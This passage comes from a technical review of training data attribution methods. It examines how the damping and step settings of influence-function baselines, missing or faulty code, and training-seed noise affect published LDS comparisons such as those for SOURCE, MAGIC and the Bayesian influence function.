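The best settings also differed between tasks. Most of these methods use a single checkpoint, so the choice of checkpoint is a setting too, though papers seldom treat it as one. On MNIST, the best results came from the model after 5 epochs (passes through the training data), but the same choice did poorly on CIFAR-2. Later checkpoints sometimes gave a lower LDS, which is strange because the theory assumes that training has finished. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question. A value that a method's inventors tuned carefully on images may work badly for a language model.

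### Why researchers rarely tune baselines

Developers can tune an ordinary classifier by trying 20 settings and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. Tuning an attribution method is slower, because comparing even two damping values usually means testing both against retrained models, and LDS needs dozens to thousands of those. Wang and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mostly copy the settings from the original papers. They don't say why, but the computation that tuning requires is a likely reason.

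The need to retrain models is a better excuse for leaving a method untuned when someone applies it to a new model than when someone publishes a comparison. A paper that reports LDS has already retrained the models, and all methods and settings can share them, so testing 20 damping values only requires recalculating the attribution scores. Wang and colleagues reused stored models in this way, and their whole study then took about 100 hours on four GPUs. Researchers who do this should choose the damping on one set of queries and report results on another, because otherwise they may pick a value that did well by chance. Removal tests are harder to tune on because each new setting requires new training runs.

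### Choosing the damping without retraining

Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the damping that needs only the trained model. They analyse an influence function that replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix $F$, which is the average over training examples of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose. With $g_q$ as the query's gradient and $\lambda$ as the damping, they define

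$$t_k = g_q^{\top}(F + \lambda I)^{-k} F\, g_q, \qquad \xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\, t_3}}$$

The derivation starts from the LDS, which is a rank correlation. Rank correlations have no useful derivative, so the LDS is replaced with the ordinary Pearson correlation, taken over all possible subsets of a given size. Under some technical assumptions, this correlation provably rises at first as $\lambda$ increases, so a little damping is better than none. It is still rising whenever a certain quantity is greater than $\xi$. Calculating that quantity would require retrained models, so the rule uses only $\xi$, which can be calculated without them. It picks the $\lambda$ that brings the average $\xi$ over a set of queries closest to 0.5.

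$\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how evenly the damped inverse weights the directions. It is close to 0 when a few flat directions get enormous weights, and close to 1 when the damping is so strong that all directions get about the same weight, which turns the method into GradDot. In the example above, $\xi$ is 0.02 with no damping, 0.35 with a damping of 0.001 and almost 1 with a damping of 0.01, so the rule would choose 0.001 from these three.

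Wang and colleagues use 0.5 because it worked, not for a theoretical reason. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, since $\xi$ changes quickly in that range.

They tested the rule on six combinations of model, dataset and projection size. Four used MNIST with logistic regression or a small network, and the others were ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 and a transformer trained on piano music. For both the Fisher-based influence function and TRAK, the chosen damping generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases came close to the best LDS in the sweep. They also tried a simpler rule that sets the damping to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of $F$, but no single percentile worked well in all six settings.

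The evidence is limited to LDS, and none of the six models was trained on text. Researchers must still choose the projection size and the checkpoint themselves. But applying the rule to all six combinations took only about ten hours on one GPU, excluding the retraining needed to check it, so researchers have little reason to leave the damping of an influence-function baseline near zero.

In the influential comparison that introduced SOURCE, Bae and colleagues ran EK-FAC as a baseline with a damping of 10⁻⁸, to be consistent with TRAK's zero. SOURCE gets its damping from the learning rate and the number of training steps. Their MNIST network trained for about 1,900 steps at a learning rate of 0.03, which implies a damping of about 0.02 (ignoring momentum), roughly two million times the value they gave EK-FAC.

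Some of SOURCE's lead may therefore come from better damping rather than from following the training run. Bae and colleagues also tested SOURCE with a single segment, which is close to an influence function with this automatic damping. They found that this version can be effective, but several segments usually work better. So following the run does seem to help, though perhaps by less than the gap between SOURCE and EK-FAC suggests.

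### LiSSA and the wrong number of steps

Bad settings can also stop a method from calculating what it is supposed to calculate. LiSSA is a common baseline that approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient $v$ by repeating the update

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde{G} + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

Here $\tilde{G}$ is an estimate of the Hessian from a random batch of examples, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the process starts from $r_0 = v$. Multiplying the final result by $\alpha$ gives the answer. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) states that, for this to work, $\alpha$ times the largest damped curvature must be at most 1.

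For a single direction with a damped curvature of 4 and $v = 1$, the right answer is 0.25. With $\alpha = 1$, the updates diverge (1, −2, 7, −20, ...). With $\alpha = 0.2$, they converge to 1.25, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.25.

A small step size avoids this problem but makes LiSSA slow in flat directions. Wang and colleagues list defaults of 0.001 for damping, the equivalent of 0.2 for step size, and 1,000 updates. With these settings, the correct weight in a completely flat direction is 1,000, but LiSSA would reach only about 181, which is the correct weight for a damping of 0.0055, more than five times the stated value. With no updates, LiSSA is the same as GradDot, the plain gradient product. Too few updates are therefore one possible reason the two methods scored almost the same when Li, Zhao and colleagues compared them with RepSim.

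LiSSA may also fail to converge if its random batches are too small, as Klochkov and Liu (2024) show in theory and in experiments in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*. They say no earlier work had addressed this. They also show how to choose LiSSA's settings from two properties of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, its largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). They see LiSSA as a baseline for validating approximations that need less compute, and don't particularly recommend it for everyday use. It can serve as that baseline only if its settings are right. Earlier papers that used LiSSA as a baseline had no such guidance on batch size, so a low score for LiSSA in one of them could be due to a failure to converge.

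LiSSA's poor reputation also has less support than it might seem. *HyperINF* (2024), which proposes a replacement, calls LiSSA's stability and convergence questionable, citing *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). But that paper found LiSSA's estimates only marginally worse than exact values on the one dataset where it could compute them, although the error grew in deeper networks.

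### Missing code and errors in code

Researchers can only run a baseline if they have code for it. Quirke and colleagues describe their Bergson library's versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar as the first open-source ones. Before Bergson, anyone who wanted to compare a new method with one of these three had to write the code themselves, get it privately or leave the method out. Bae and colleagues omitted TRAK from their WikiText-2 comparison because it had no public implementation for language modelling, although they used the official TRAK code on other tasks.

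Quirke and colleagues checked Bergson by repeating an experiment from the MAGIC paper, in which Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText. They used 50 queries and 400 retrained models. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | LDS (rank correlation) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
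| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

Quirke and colleagues could not copy Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment exactly. The original paper doesn't give the batch size for GPT-2, so they used 64. They also changed a constant called root-epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. The optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. When that average is close to zero, the derivative of the division becomes very large, which is a problem for MAGIC because it differentiates through every update. Root-epsilon is added inside the square root to keep the derivative from getting that large. Quirke and colleagues call the constant sensitive, and changing it also changes how the model trains, so the results for all four methods come from a model slightly different from the original.

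The table is convincing evidence against a serious coding error in MAGIC, because a method with such an error is very unlikely to reach 0.98, even in a test that holds all randomness fixed. The evidence is weaker for the other methods. Quirke and colleagues call their SOURCE and EK-FAC scores comparable to the published ones, but the original SOURCE experiment removed half of the data and averaged over seeds, so similar numbers could be a coincidence. TrackStar had no published LDS to compare with. Quirke and colleagues say its low score fits the amount of gradient compression it uses, here 1,024 numbers per module, but a coding error could also have lowered it.

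The coding problems that Quirke and colleagues document in other libraries are minor. In dattri, an earlier attribution library, storing gradients crashed at a batch size of 5,000 but worked at 500, and EK-FAC needed a patch to run on language models. In Kronfluence, the library that Bae and colleagues used for EK-FAC, a function for splitting a model across GPUs fails if some parameters are frozen. These faults all stop a run, so a researcher would notice them. A wrong sign or a missing layer would be more worrying, because it would produce a plausible but lower score. These examples are therefore very weak evidence about coding errors, and they don't show that such an error lowered any published baseline's score.

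### Why EK-FAC's scores from different papers don't compare

Three papers measured EK-FAC's LDS on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on WikiText, which sounds like the same test. The details show otherwise.

| | Bae and colleagues | Ilyas and Engstrom | Quirke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (maximum) | 0.00003 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Batch size | 8 | not given | 64 |
| Training data removed | 50% | 1% to 20% | not given |
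| Random seeds | average of 5 | fixed | fixed |
| EK-FAC damping | 10⁻⁸ | not given | not given |
| EK-FAC's LDS | given only in a chart | below 0.4 | 0.257 |

The learning rates alone differ by a factor of 27, so the models have learned different things from the fine-tuning data. Bae and colleagues tested whether EK-FAC could predict the average result of training on half the data, while Ilyas and Engstrom tested whether it could predict one particular run with a small part of the data missing. Bae and colleagues also used as many seeds as they could, because using more seeds raised LDS, including for the baselines.

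We therefore learn almost nothing about which method is better by comparing EK-FAC's 0.257 from Quirke and colleagues with a new method's 0.35 from another experiment. Even within one paper, EK-FAC's score depends heavily on the model. For example, it scores at chance level on Ilyas and Engstrom's two-billion-parameter model.

Ilyas and Engstrom don't report the damping for EK-FAC or the projection size for TRAK, so a reader can't tell how much tuning would have helped either method. Better tuning is unlikely to have changed the winner, though the size of the gap is less certain. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods about 0.25. Even if better damping tripled the lower score, as it did for one method in Wang and colleagues' experiments, it would reach only 0.75.

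### Cheaper versions under the same name

Many comparisons use a reduced version of a method to save compute. Jiao and colleagues ran LESS with one checkpoint instead of three, and Yu and colleagues ran TrackStar without two of its corrections. Wang and colleagues restricted one of their influence functions to the last layer because the full Hessian didn't fit in memory. These papers all disclose the change, but it isn't visible from the method's short name in a results table, and later papers may cite only the number.

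The version of a baseline used in a comparison can determine which method scores highest. TRAK normally averages over several trained models. Bae and colleagues first gave every method checkpoints from a single training run, and SOURCE had the highest LDS on all the tasks in their main comparison. When they gave every method ten models, TRAK, EK-FAC and SOURCE all improved greatly, and SOURCE lost its lead on CIFAR-10. A comparison that included only the single-model version of TRAK would not have shown this change.

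A paper's version of a baseline can also be stronger than the original. Bae and colleagues applied EK-FAC to attention layers as well as the multilayer-perceptron layers that Grosse and colleagues had used. They also ran TracIn on full gradients, explaining that they skipped compression to get a stronger baseline. Given these choices, their use of almost no damping was more likely an oversight than an attempt to make EK-FAC look bad.

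Methods with different names can be very similar. Wang and colleagues show that TRAK's formula is nearly the same as the Fisher-based influence function. The two methods' training gradients are identical once TRAK's weighting is included, and their approximations of the Hessian approach the same matrix as the dataset grows. In practice, TRAK's developers also dropped one part of the formula, a matrix that weights the training examples, because the method worked slightly better without it. A gap between "TRAK" and "influence functions" in a results table may therefore come mostly from differences in damping, projection and the number of models.

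### Are influence functions fragile?

Better code won't help a method that scores badly because its assumptions don't hold. Influence functions assume that training has found a single best set of parameters. Bae and colleagues tested them without this condition by training models for only three epochs on data in which 30% of the labels or target values were wrong. EK-FAC did worse than TracIn on these models, although it had done better on fully trained ones. They also trained models on one dataset and then another, and used each method to estimate the influence of the first. Influence functions can't separate the two stages, so they treated both datasets as one. SOURCE did well in both experiments. This is good evidence that it works in a wider range of settings, but not that it is better when training has converged.

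Researchers have disagreed for longer about whether influence functions work in deep networks at all. Basu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that influence functions are fragile. They trained very small networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and calculated the exact Hessian. They then removed influential training examples one at a time, retrained, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss. In a network with one hidden layer, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations.

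Weight decay penalizes large parameters during training. It adds a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, as damping does. But a model with weight decay was also trained under that penalty, so the formula describes the model it is applied to. The Hessian of the network without weight decay could not be inverted, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001 after training.

On larger networks the results were mixed. The table gives the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss.

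| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not run | not run |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Accuracy falls as the networks get deeper when they are trained with weight decay, but on CIFAR-10 this pattern disappears without it, and ResNet-18 does much better. Each figure comes from one test image and only 40 training examples, so errors of 0.2 or 0.3 would not be surprising. Correlations also varied widely with the choice of test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small convolutional network trained with weight decay. Basu and colleagues used the same amount of weight decay for every network and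 suggest that some may have needed a different amount, so their results mix the effect of depth with the effect of poorly tuned weight decay.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each type of network and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the disagreement with the earlier paper to its lack of statistical testing. But they also changed the experiment by calculating scores for only the last layer and retraining only that layer. With the other layers fixed, this is a form of logistic regression, where influence functions are known to be accurate however deep the rest of the network is. Their result is therefore weak evidence about influence functions for a whole network.

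The two teams agree about larger models. Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small network trained on MNIST, and the correlation fell sharply for bigger networks. They attribute this to the way researchers check the scores. To save compute, both teams started retraining from the already trained parameters instead of from scratch. On MNIST, Epifano and colleagues saw the test loss jump during this retraining, which suggests that the model was moving to a different solution and not just adjusting to the missing example. But Basu and colleagues had compared the two ways of retraining and found similar results. Epifano and colleagues concede that they can't say exactly where the procedure fails, and even if the check is flawed, that would not show that influence functions are accurate.

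A third view is that both papers compare influence functions with the wrong thing. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the damped formula estimates the more local effect that Grosse and colleagues later adopted as their target. The technical name for this effect is the proximal Bregman response. Starting from the current parameters $\theta_0$, one looks for the parameters that minimise

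$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, h_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

$D$ measures how far the model's outputs $h_\theta(x_i)$ on the training data have moved from their current values. The middle term adds weight $\epsilon$ to the example $z_m$, or takes weight away if $\epsilon$ is negative. The last term penalises changes to the parameters. This problem makes sense even if training stopped early. The influence function with a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian gives the exact solution for a linearised version of the model.

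The damping $\lambda$ is the strength of the last penalty in this formula, so changing it changes the question as well as how easy the matrix is to invert. A researcher who tunes $\lambda$ for a high LDS is looking for the local question whose answer best matches what happens after retraining.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, compares its estimates directly with this local response instead of with the effect of reweighting the training objective. That is a fair test of whether the calculation is right, but it doesn't show that influence functions predict retraining well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that their original form performs poorly in practice. Most papers that use influence functions as a baseline score them on retraining. In those papers, a low score for a deep network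 probably reflects both bad settings and a real limit of the method, and only a tuned baseline can show how much each contributes.

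## How much of a reported gain is training noise?

Careful tuning doesn't settle a comparison, because the retraining results that every method has to predict vary with the random seed. Benchmarks treat these results as the true effect of removing data, but they are only estimates, and their error can hide a real difference between two methods or create a false one.

### Noise in the effect of one example

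K and Søgaard (2021) recommended averaging attribution scores over several runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, also looked at how widely the effects vary around the average, and compared the size of training noise with the effect of removing one example.

They used datasets small enough to test every pair of training example and query. One had 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 900 queries, and the other had 500 training images from CIFAR-10 and 500 queries. They trained a two-layer network with and without each training example, using ten sets of starting parameters, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then used a t-test to check whether the average effect of removing the example differed from zero.

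The average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the starting parameters and varied only the order of the data, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Larger models were noisier. With a third layer, the digits figure rose from 0.025 to 0.370, and with a partly fine-tuned vision transformer it rose to 0.786. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often exceeds the effect of a single example. They recommend evaluating methods only on pairs with a clear effect, which were rare but appeared in most of their experiments.

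The p-values probably exaggerate the problem. Even if no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so 0.692 is suspiciously high. A likely reason is that the runs with and without an example shared their starting parameters, which cancels part of the noise in the average effect, but the variance in the test also includes comparisons between runs with different starting parameters. A test on the paired differences might have detected more real effects.

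Nguyen and colleagues also found that the average scores from influence functions, GradDot and GradSim didn't correlate with the average leave-one-out effects on the digits. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, since even a perfect method can't correlate well with measurements that are largely noise. GradSim's scores had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, making them far more stable than the effects they were supposed to estimate, which Nguyen and colleagues call overconfident. A researcher who saw similar GradSim scores from several seeds could mistake that consistency for accuracy.

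### The ceiling on a correlation

LDS reduces this problem by changing much of the training set at once, but some noise remains. Write the output of a model trained on subset $S$ with seed $\xi$ as

$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi)$$

where $F(S)$ is the average output over all possible seeds and $\varepsilon$ is the deviation due to this one. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of $F$ across subsets, which is the signal, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance due to seeds. If the tester averages $R$ seeds per subset, the variance of the measured outputs is $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$.

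An attribution method predicts $g(S)$. If the noise is independent of the prediction, it doesn't change the covariance between predicted and measured outputs. It only increases the variance in the denominator of the correlation, so

$$\text{Corr}(g, \bar f_R) = \text{Corr}(g, F) \times \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}$$

The square root is the ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect method could be expected to reach. The formula is for the ordinary Pearson correlation, but the effect on rank correlations is very similar. Suppose the seed variance is four times the subset variance:

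| Seeds per subset | Ceiling | Method with true correlation 0.6 | Method with true correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The better method stays ahead with one seed, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.045, so other errors can more easily erase it.

A ratio of four is realistic for some tasks. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates the ratio of seed variance to subset variance on three common benchmarks, including QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The ceilings below follow from the paper's median ratios.

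| Benchmark | Seed variance ÷ subset variance | Ceiling, 1 seed | Ceiling, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Much of the difference is probably because the image models started from random parameters, while the two language models started from the same pretrained parameters every time.

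On CIFAR-10, a method can therefore appear better than one in another paper just because it was tested with more seeds. A method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.39 with five seeds and 0.49 with 100. Within a single paper, the noise lowers every method's score on a given query by the same factor, so it usually makes a real lead look smaller without favouring either method.

Researchers can easily satisfy the independence assumption by using different seeds for the models that supply the attribution scores and the models that test them. The assumption doesn't hold when a test fixes all randomness, as the MAGIC experiments did. The method then has to predict the effect of the seed too, so this ceiling doesn't apply.

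### Too few subsets

The limited number of subsets adds a second error. For one query with a true correlation near zero, the standard error of the LDS is about $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, where $M$ is the number of subsets. With 50 subsets this is 0.14, so one query isn't enough to distinguish a method that scores 0.3 from one that scores 0.4.

Averaging over queries helps, but all the queries share the same retrained models, so an unusual set of models can push many of them in the same direction. If the error for one query is $s$ and the errors of any two queries have correlation $r$, the error of an average over $Q$ queries is

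$$s\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{Q}}$$

With 2,000 queries and $s = 0.14$, the standard error of the mean would be 0.003 if errors were independent across queries. If they had a correlation of $r = 0.1$, it would be 0.044, and adding more queries would barely reduce it.

On CIFAR-10, however, the correlation appears to be much smaller. Vary and colleagues estimated TRAK's LDS from four subsets at a time, averaged it over 2,000 queries, and corrected for a bias that small numbers of subsets cause. Their estimates were typically off by 3.2% of the score they got from 300 subsets. With four subsets, the error for a single query is around 0.5 or more, so the average can be this accurate only if the errors of different queries are nearly independent, with $r$ below about 0.005. With the same $r$, 50 subsets would leave an error of less than 0.01.

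That experiment averaged over 40 seeds per subset, which removes most of the training noise. Results for different queries may also be more correlated in language modelling, where one poorly trained model can have a higher loss on every document. So researchers should check how correlated the results are before treating 2,000 queries as 2,000 independent measurements. They can do this directly by resampling the subsets, recomputing both methods' scores each time, and measuring how much the difference between the scores varies. This also makes use of scoring both methods against the same noisy models.

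### Correcting the LDS

Training more seeds raises the ceiling, but with a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it, a correction that Charles Spearman proposed for correlations in 1904. They train at least two models on each subset and calculate how much the outputs differ between seeds, which gives an estimate $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ of the seed variance. The corrected correlation is

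$$\hat\rho_{\text{corr}} = \frac{\widehat{\text{Cov}}(g, \bar f_R)}{\sqrt{\widehat{\text{Var}}(g)\,\big(\widehat{\text{Var}}(\bar f_R) - \hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R\big)}}$$

For example, suppose the outputs averaged over two seeds have a variance of 3 across subsets, and the seed variance is 4. Averaging two seeds leaves a noise variance of 4/2 = 2, so the signal variance is 3 − 2 = 1. Correcting for this noise raises an observed correlation of 0.35 to 0.35 × √3 ≈ 0.6.

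They prove that the typical error of the corrected score shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of training runs. Their bound for plain averaging shrinks only as one over the cube root, even with the best split between seeds and subsets. By these bounds, halving the error takes four times as many runs with the correction and eight times as many without it.

The correction works on Pearson correlations, whereas the LDS is a rank correlation. To convert between them, Vary and colleagues assume that predicted and measured outputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which gives

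$$\rho_{\text{rank}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right)$$

Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of models, the actual rank correlations differed from the values predicted under this assumption by less than 0.006 on average. The outputs on QNLI and WikiText-2 weren't quite Gaussian, but this had little effect on the scores. The WikiText-2 experiment also departs from the setting of the proofs because it used the same seeds for every subset.

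They remove the bias from using few subsets with a separate formula:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the ordinary rank correlation and $\hat\tau$ is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of subsets that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. With Gaussian data and a true rank correlation of 0.48, the ordinary estimate is too low by about 0.09 with four subsets but only 0.004 with 100. This bias made up most of the remaining error in the experiments, because averaging over queries had removed most of the random error. At the usual 100 subsets, the bias is too small to matter for most comparisons, so the formula is more useful for reducing the number of subsets. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

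The noise correction also reduces the number of training runs needed. Many papers report a five-seed LDS, which Vary and colleagues could reproduce from two seeds with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs at the same accuracy. They released the outputs of the retrained models behind these results. For CIFAR-10, they trained 40 models on each of 300 subsets, and for QNLI and WikiText-2, they trained 20 models on each of 400 subsets. The outputs cover 481 queries for WikiText-2 and 2,000 for each of the other two benchmarks.

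These retraining banks total 28,000 training runs. Every run leaves out half the data, and the largest model has 124 million parameters, so the savings might differ for larger models or when less data is removed.

Vary and colleagues don't report that their corrections change the ranking of any published methods, and there is little reason to expect the noise correction to do so. It scales up every method's score on a query by the same factor, so the order could change only if the methods did well on different queries. Published scores can also be reproducible when researchers match the details. On WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues got a five-seed LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC with ten models, close to the 0.468 reported earlier for the same setup.

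Rankings are more likely to change because of randomness in the attribution scores themselves. Scores from one trained model differ from those of another, and averaging over several models helps some methods more than others. This may be why SOURCE lost its lead on CIFAR-10 when Bae and colleagues used ten models for every method. Vary and colleagues can predict a method's LDS with many models from its results with only two. Their predictions are usually within 0.008, though single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five models. Researchers could use this approach to check whether a lead would remain after averaging over many models, without computing scores for all of them.

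But a more precise LDS doesn't make a comparison fair. Vary and colleagues ran EK-FAC with a damping of 10⁻⁸, the same near-zero value that may have lowered its score in the SOURCE paper. Their corrections give an accurate score for EK-FAC at that damping, but they don't measure how well a tuned version would perform.

### The case of the Bayesian influence function

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) shows how noise and tuning can affect a state-of-the-art claim. The method avoids the Hessian by starting from the trained parameters and taking many training steps with added random noise, while a penalty keeps the parameters close to where they started. At each step it records the loss on every training example and every query. The score is

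$$\text{BIF}(z_m, z_q) = -\text{Cov}_\gamma\big(L(z_m, \theta),\, L(z_q, \theta)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together, the method treats the example as helpful for that query. To a first approximation, and under assumptions that neural networks don't meet, this equals the influence function with damping $\gamma$.

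Claims about the BIF's accuracy grew over time. The 2025 workshop abstract of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution*, by Kreer, Wu and colleagues, described the BIF's initial results as comparable to those of state-of-the-art methods such as EK-FAC. The abstract of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, claims "state-of-the-art results on predicting retraining experiments", but the main text describes the BIF only as matching the state of the art.

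The main evidence comes from a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers repeated the whole experiment five times with new seeds and reported means with standard errors. The BIF scored slightly higher than EK-FAC when the pool of training images was small and slightly lower when it was large, though the latter difference was within the margin of error. Both methods beat a plain gradient product and TRAK, which the researchers ran with a single checkpoint and included mainly for reference. These results support a tie between the BIF and EK-FAC, but even that may overstate the BIF's relative performance, since EK-FAC again ran with a damping of 10⁻⁸.

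The BIF's small lead with small pools is also hard to interpret, because the retrained models trained so briefly that they provide only weak evidence about fully trained networks. The scores came from a model trained for eight epochs, but the retrained models trained for only one. When the pool was a tenth of the data, each subset contained at most about 3,300 images. At a batch size of 1,024, one epoch was therefore at most four training steps, after a short warm-up on separate images.

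For language, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 100 random halves of the data. GradSim is the paper's name for the unscaled gradient product, usually known as GradDot.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GradDot | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC and below the simplest gradient method, even though 0.110 was its best result from a wide search over settings. The paper doesn't specify what the standard deviations measure. If they measure the spread over the 256 queries, the standard error of the BIF's average would be about 0.007 (ignoring that the queries share models), and the gap would be clear. If they measure the spread over repeated experiments, the gap is only about one standard deviation. Under either reading, the table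 doesn't support a state-of-the-art claim for language models.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* acknowledges the weak language result and attributes it to the difficulty of choosing settings for the random steps. It also presents speed as an advantage for large models. On the largest Pythia model compared, with 2.8 billion parameters, the BIF scored a small set of examples about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. On the small image network, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF. Nobody retrained models as large as that Pythia model to check the scores, so the BIF's speed advantage and its competitive accuracy come from different models.

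LDS varied substantially across the five CIFAR-10 runs, but it rose and fell together for the BIF, EK-FAC and the gradient product. The researchers suggest that either LDS is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the real effects of individual examples. A simpler possibility is that all three methods computed their scores from the same checkpoint, so an unusual checkpoint affected them all. The paper's formula may also matter, because it correlates predicted and measured losses across queries for each subset, whereas the standard LDS correlates them across subsets for each query. This could just be a slip in the notation, but if the code did the same, LDS would depend heavily on which queries had high losses under that run's models.

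Because the methods' scores rise and fall together between runs, their separate error bars exaggerate the uncertainty about which method is better. If one method beat the other by 0.02 in all five runs, that would be fairly good evidence of a small lead, even if both scores varied by 0.1 between runs. The average of the five differences, with its standard error, is the useful figure for comparing them.

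### Would exact leave-one-out runs be better?

*Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* announced the BIF paper on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked why researchers don't replace LDS with something more exact. The commenter proposed training 1,000 models, each with one data point missing. Fast training code can now train a model of GPT-2's size in a little over two minutes on eight GPUs, so they estimated that all the runs would take about 38 hours and cost around $1,000.

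The computation is affordable, but the results would be almost entirely noise. For a rough idea of how much, suppose the effects of training examples simply add up. The variance across random halves of a dataset of $N$ examples is then about $N\tau^2/4$, where $\tau$ is the typical effect of one example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the seed variance is 3.43 times the subset variance. The seed variance is therefore about 43,000 times $\tau^2$, and the ceiling for a test with one run per removed image is

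$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + 43{,}000}} \approx 0.005$$

With one seed, the LDS ceiling is 0.48. Raising the leave-one-out ceiling even to 0.5 would take about 14,000 seeds for each removed image. The ratio would probably differ for the commenter's language model, but its training set of 730 million tokens is also large, so removing one document would rarely have a measurable effect. Bae and colleagues saw LDS drop sharply when each subset left out only one example.

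Some examples have effects much larger than $\tau$, which leave-one-out runs can measure. For an image with 50 times the typical effect, about 35 runs with it and 35 without it would be enough to make the standard error as small as the effect. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' recommendation to evaluate methods on pairs with little noise. But someone has to find those pairs first, and if an attribution method selects them, the test will favour that method and others like it.

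Fixing the seed would make the 1,000 results repeatable but no more informative about the data. In ordinary training, removing one example can slightly change an early update, and later updates can amplify the difference until the model differs as much as if it had been trained with a new seed. The measured effect would then be exact for that seed but could have the opposite sign with another.

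## Can two sound tests rank the same methods differently?

A training example can raise a model's loss on a query under one random seed and lower it on average over many seeds. Both effects are real, so a test of either is sound, but a method that predicts one well may predict the other badly. "Influence" can also mean the effect of training the finished model further. All of these effects depend on which of the model's behaviours the tester measures.

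Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence by three choices. These are the behaviour $B$ to measure, the intervention on the training example (such as removing it or giving it extra weight), and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model. The influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is then

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\big]$$

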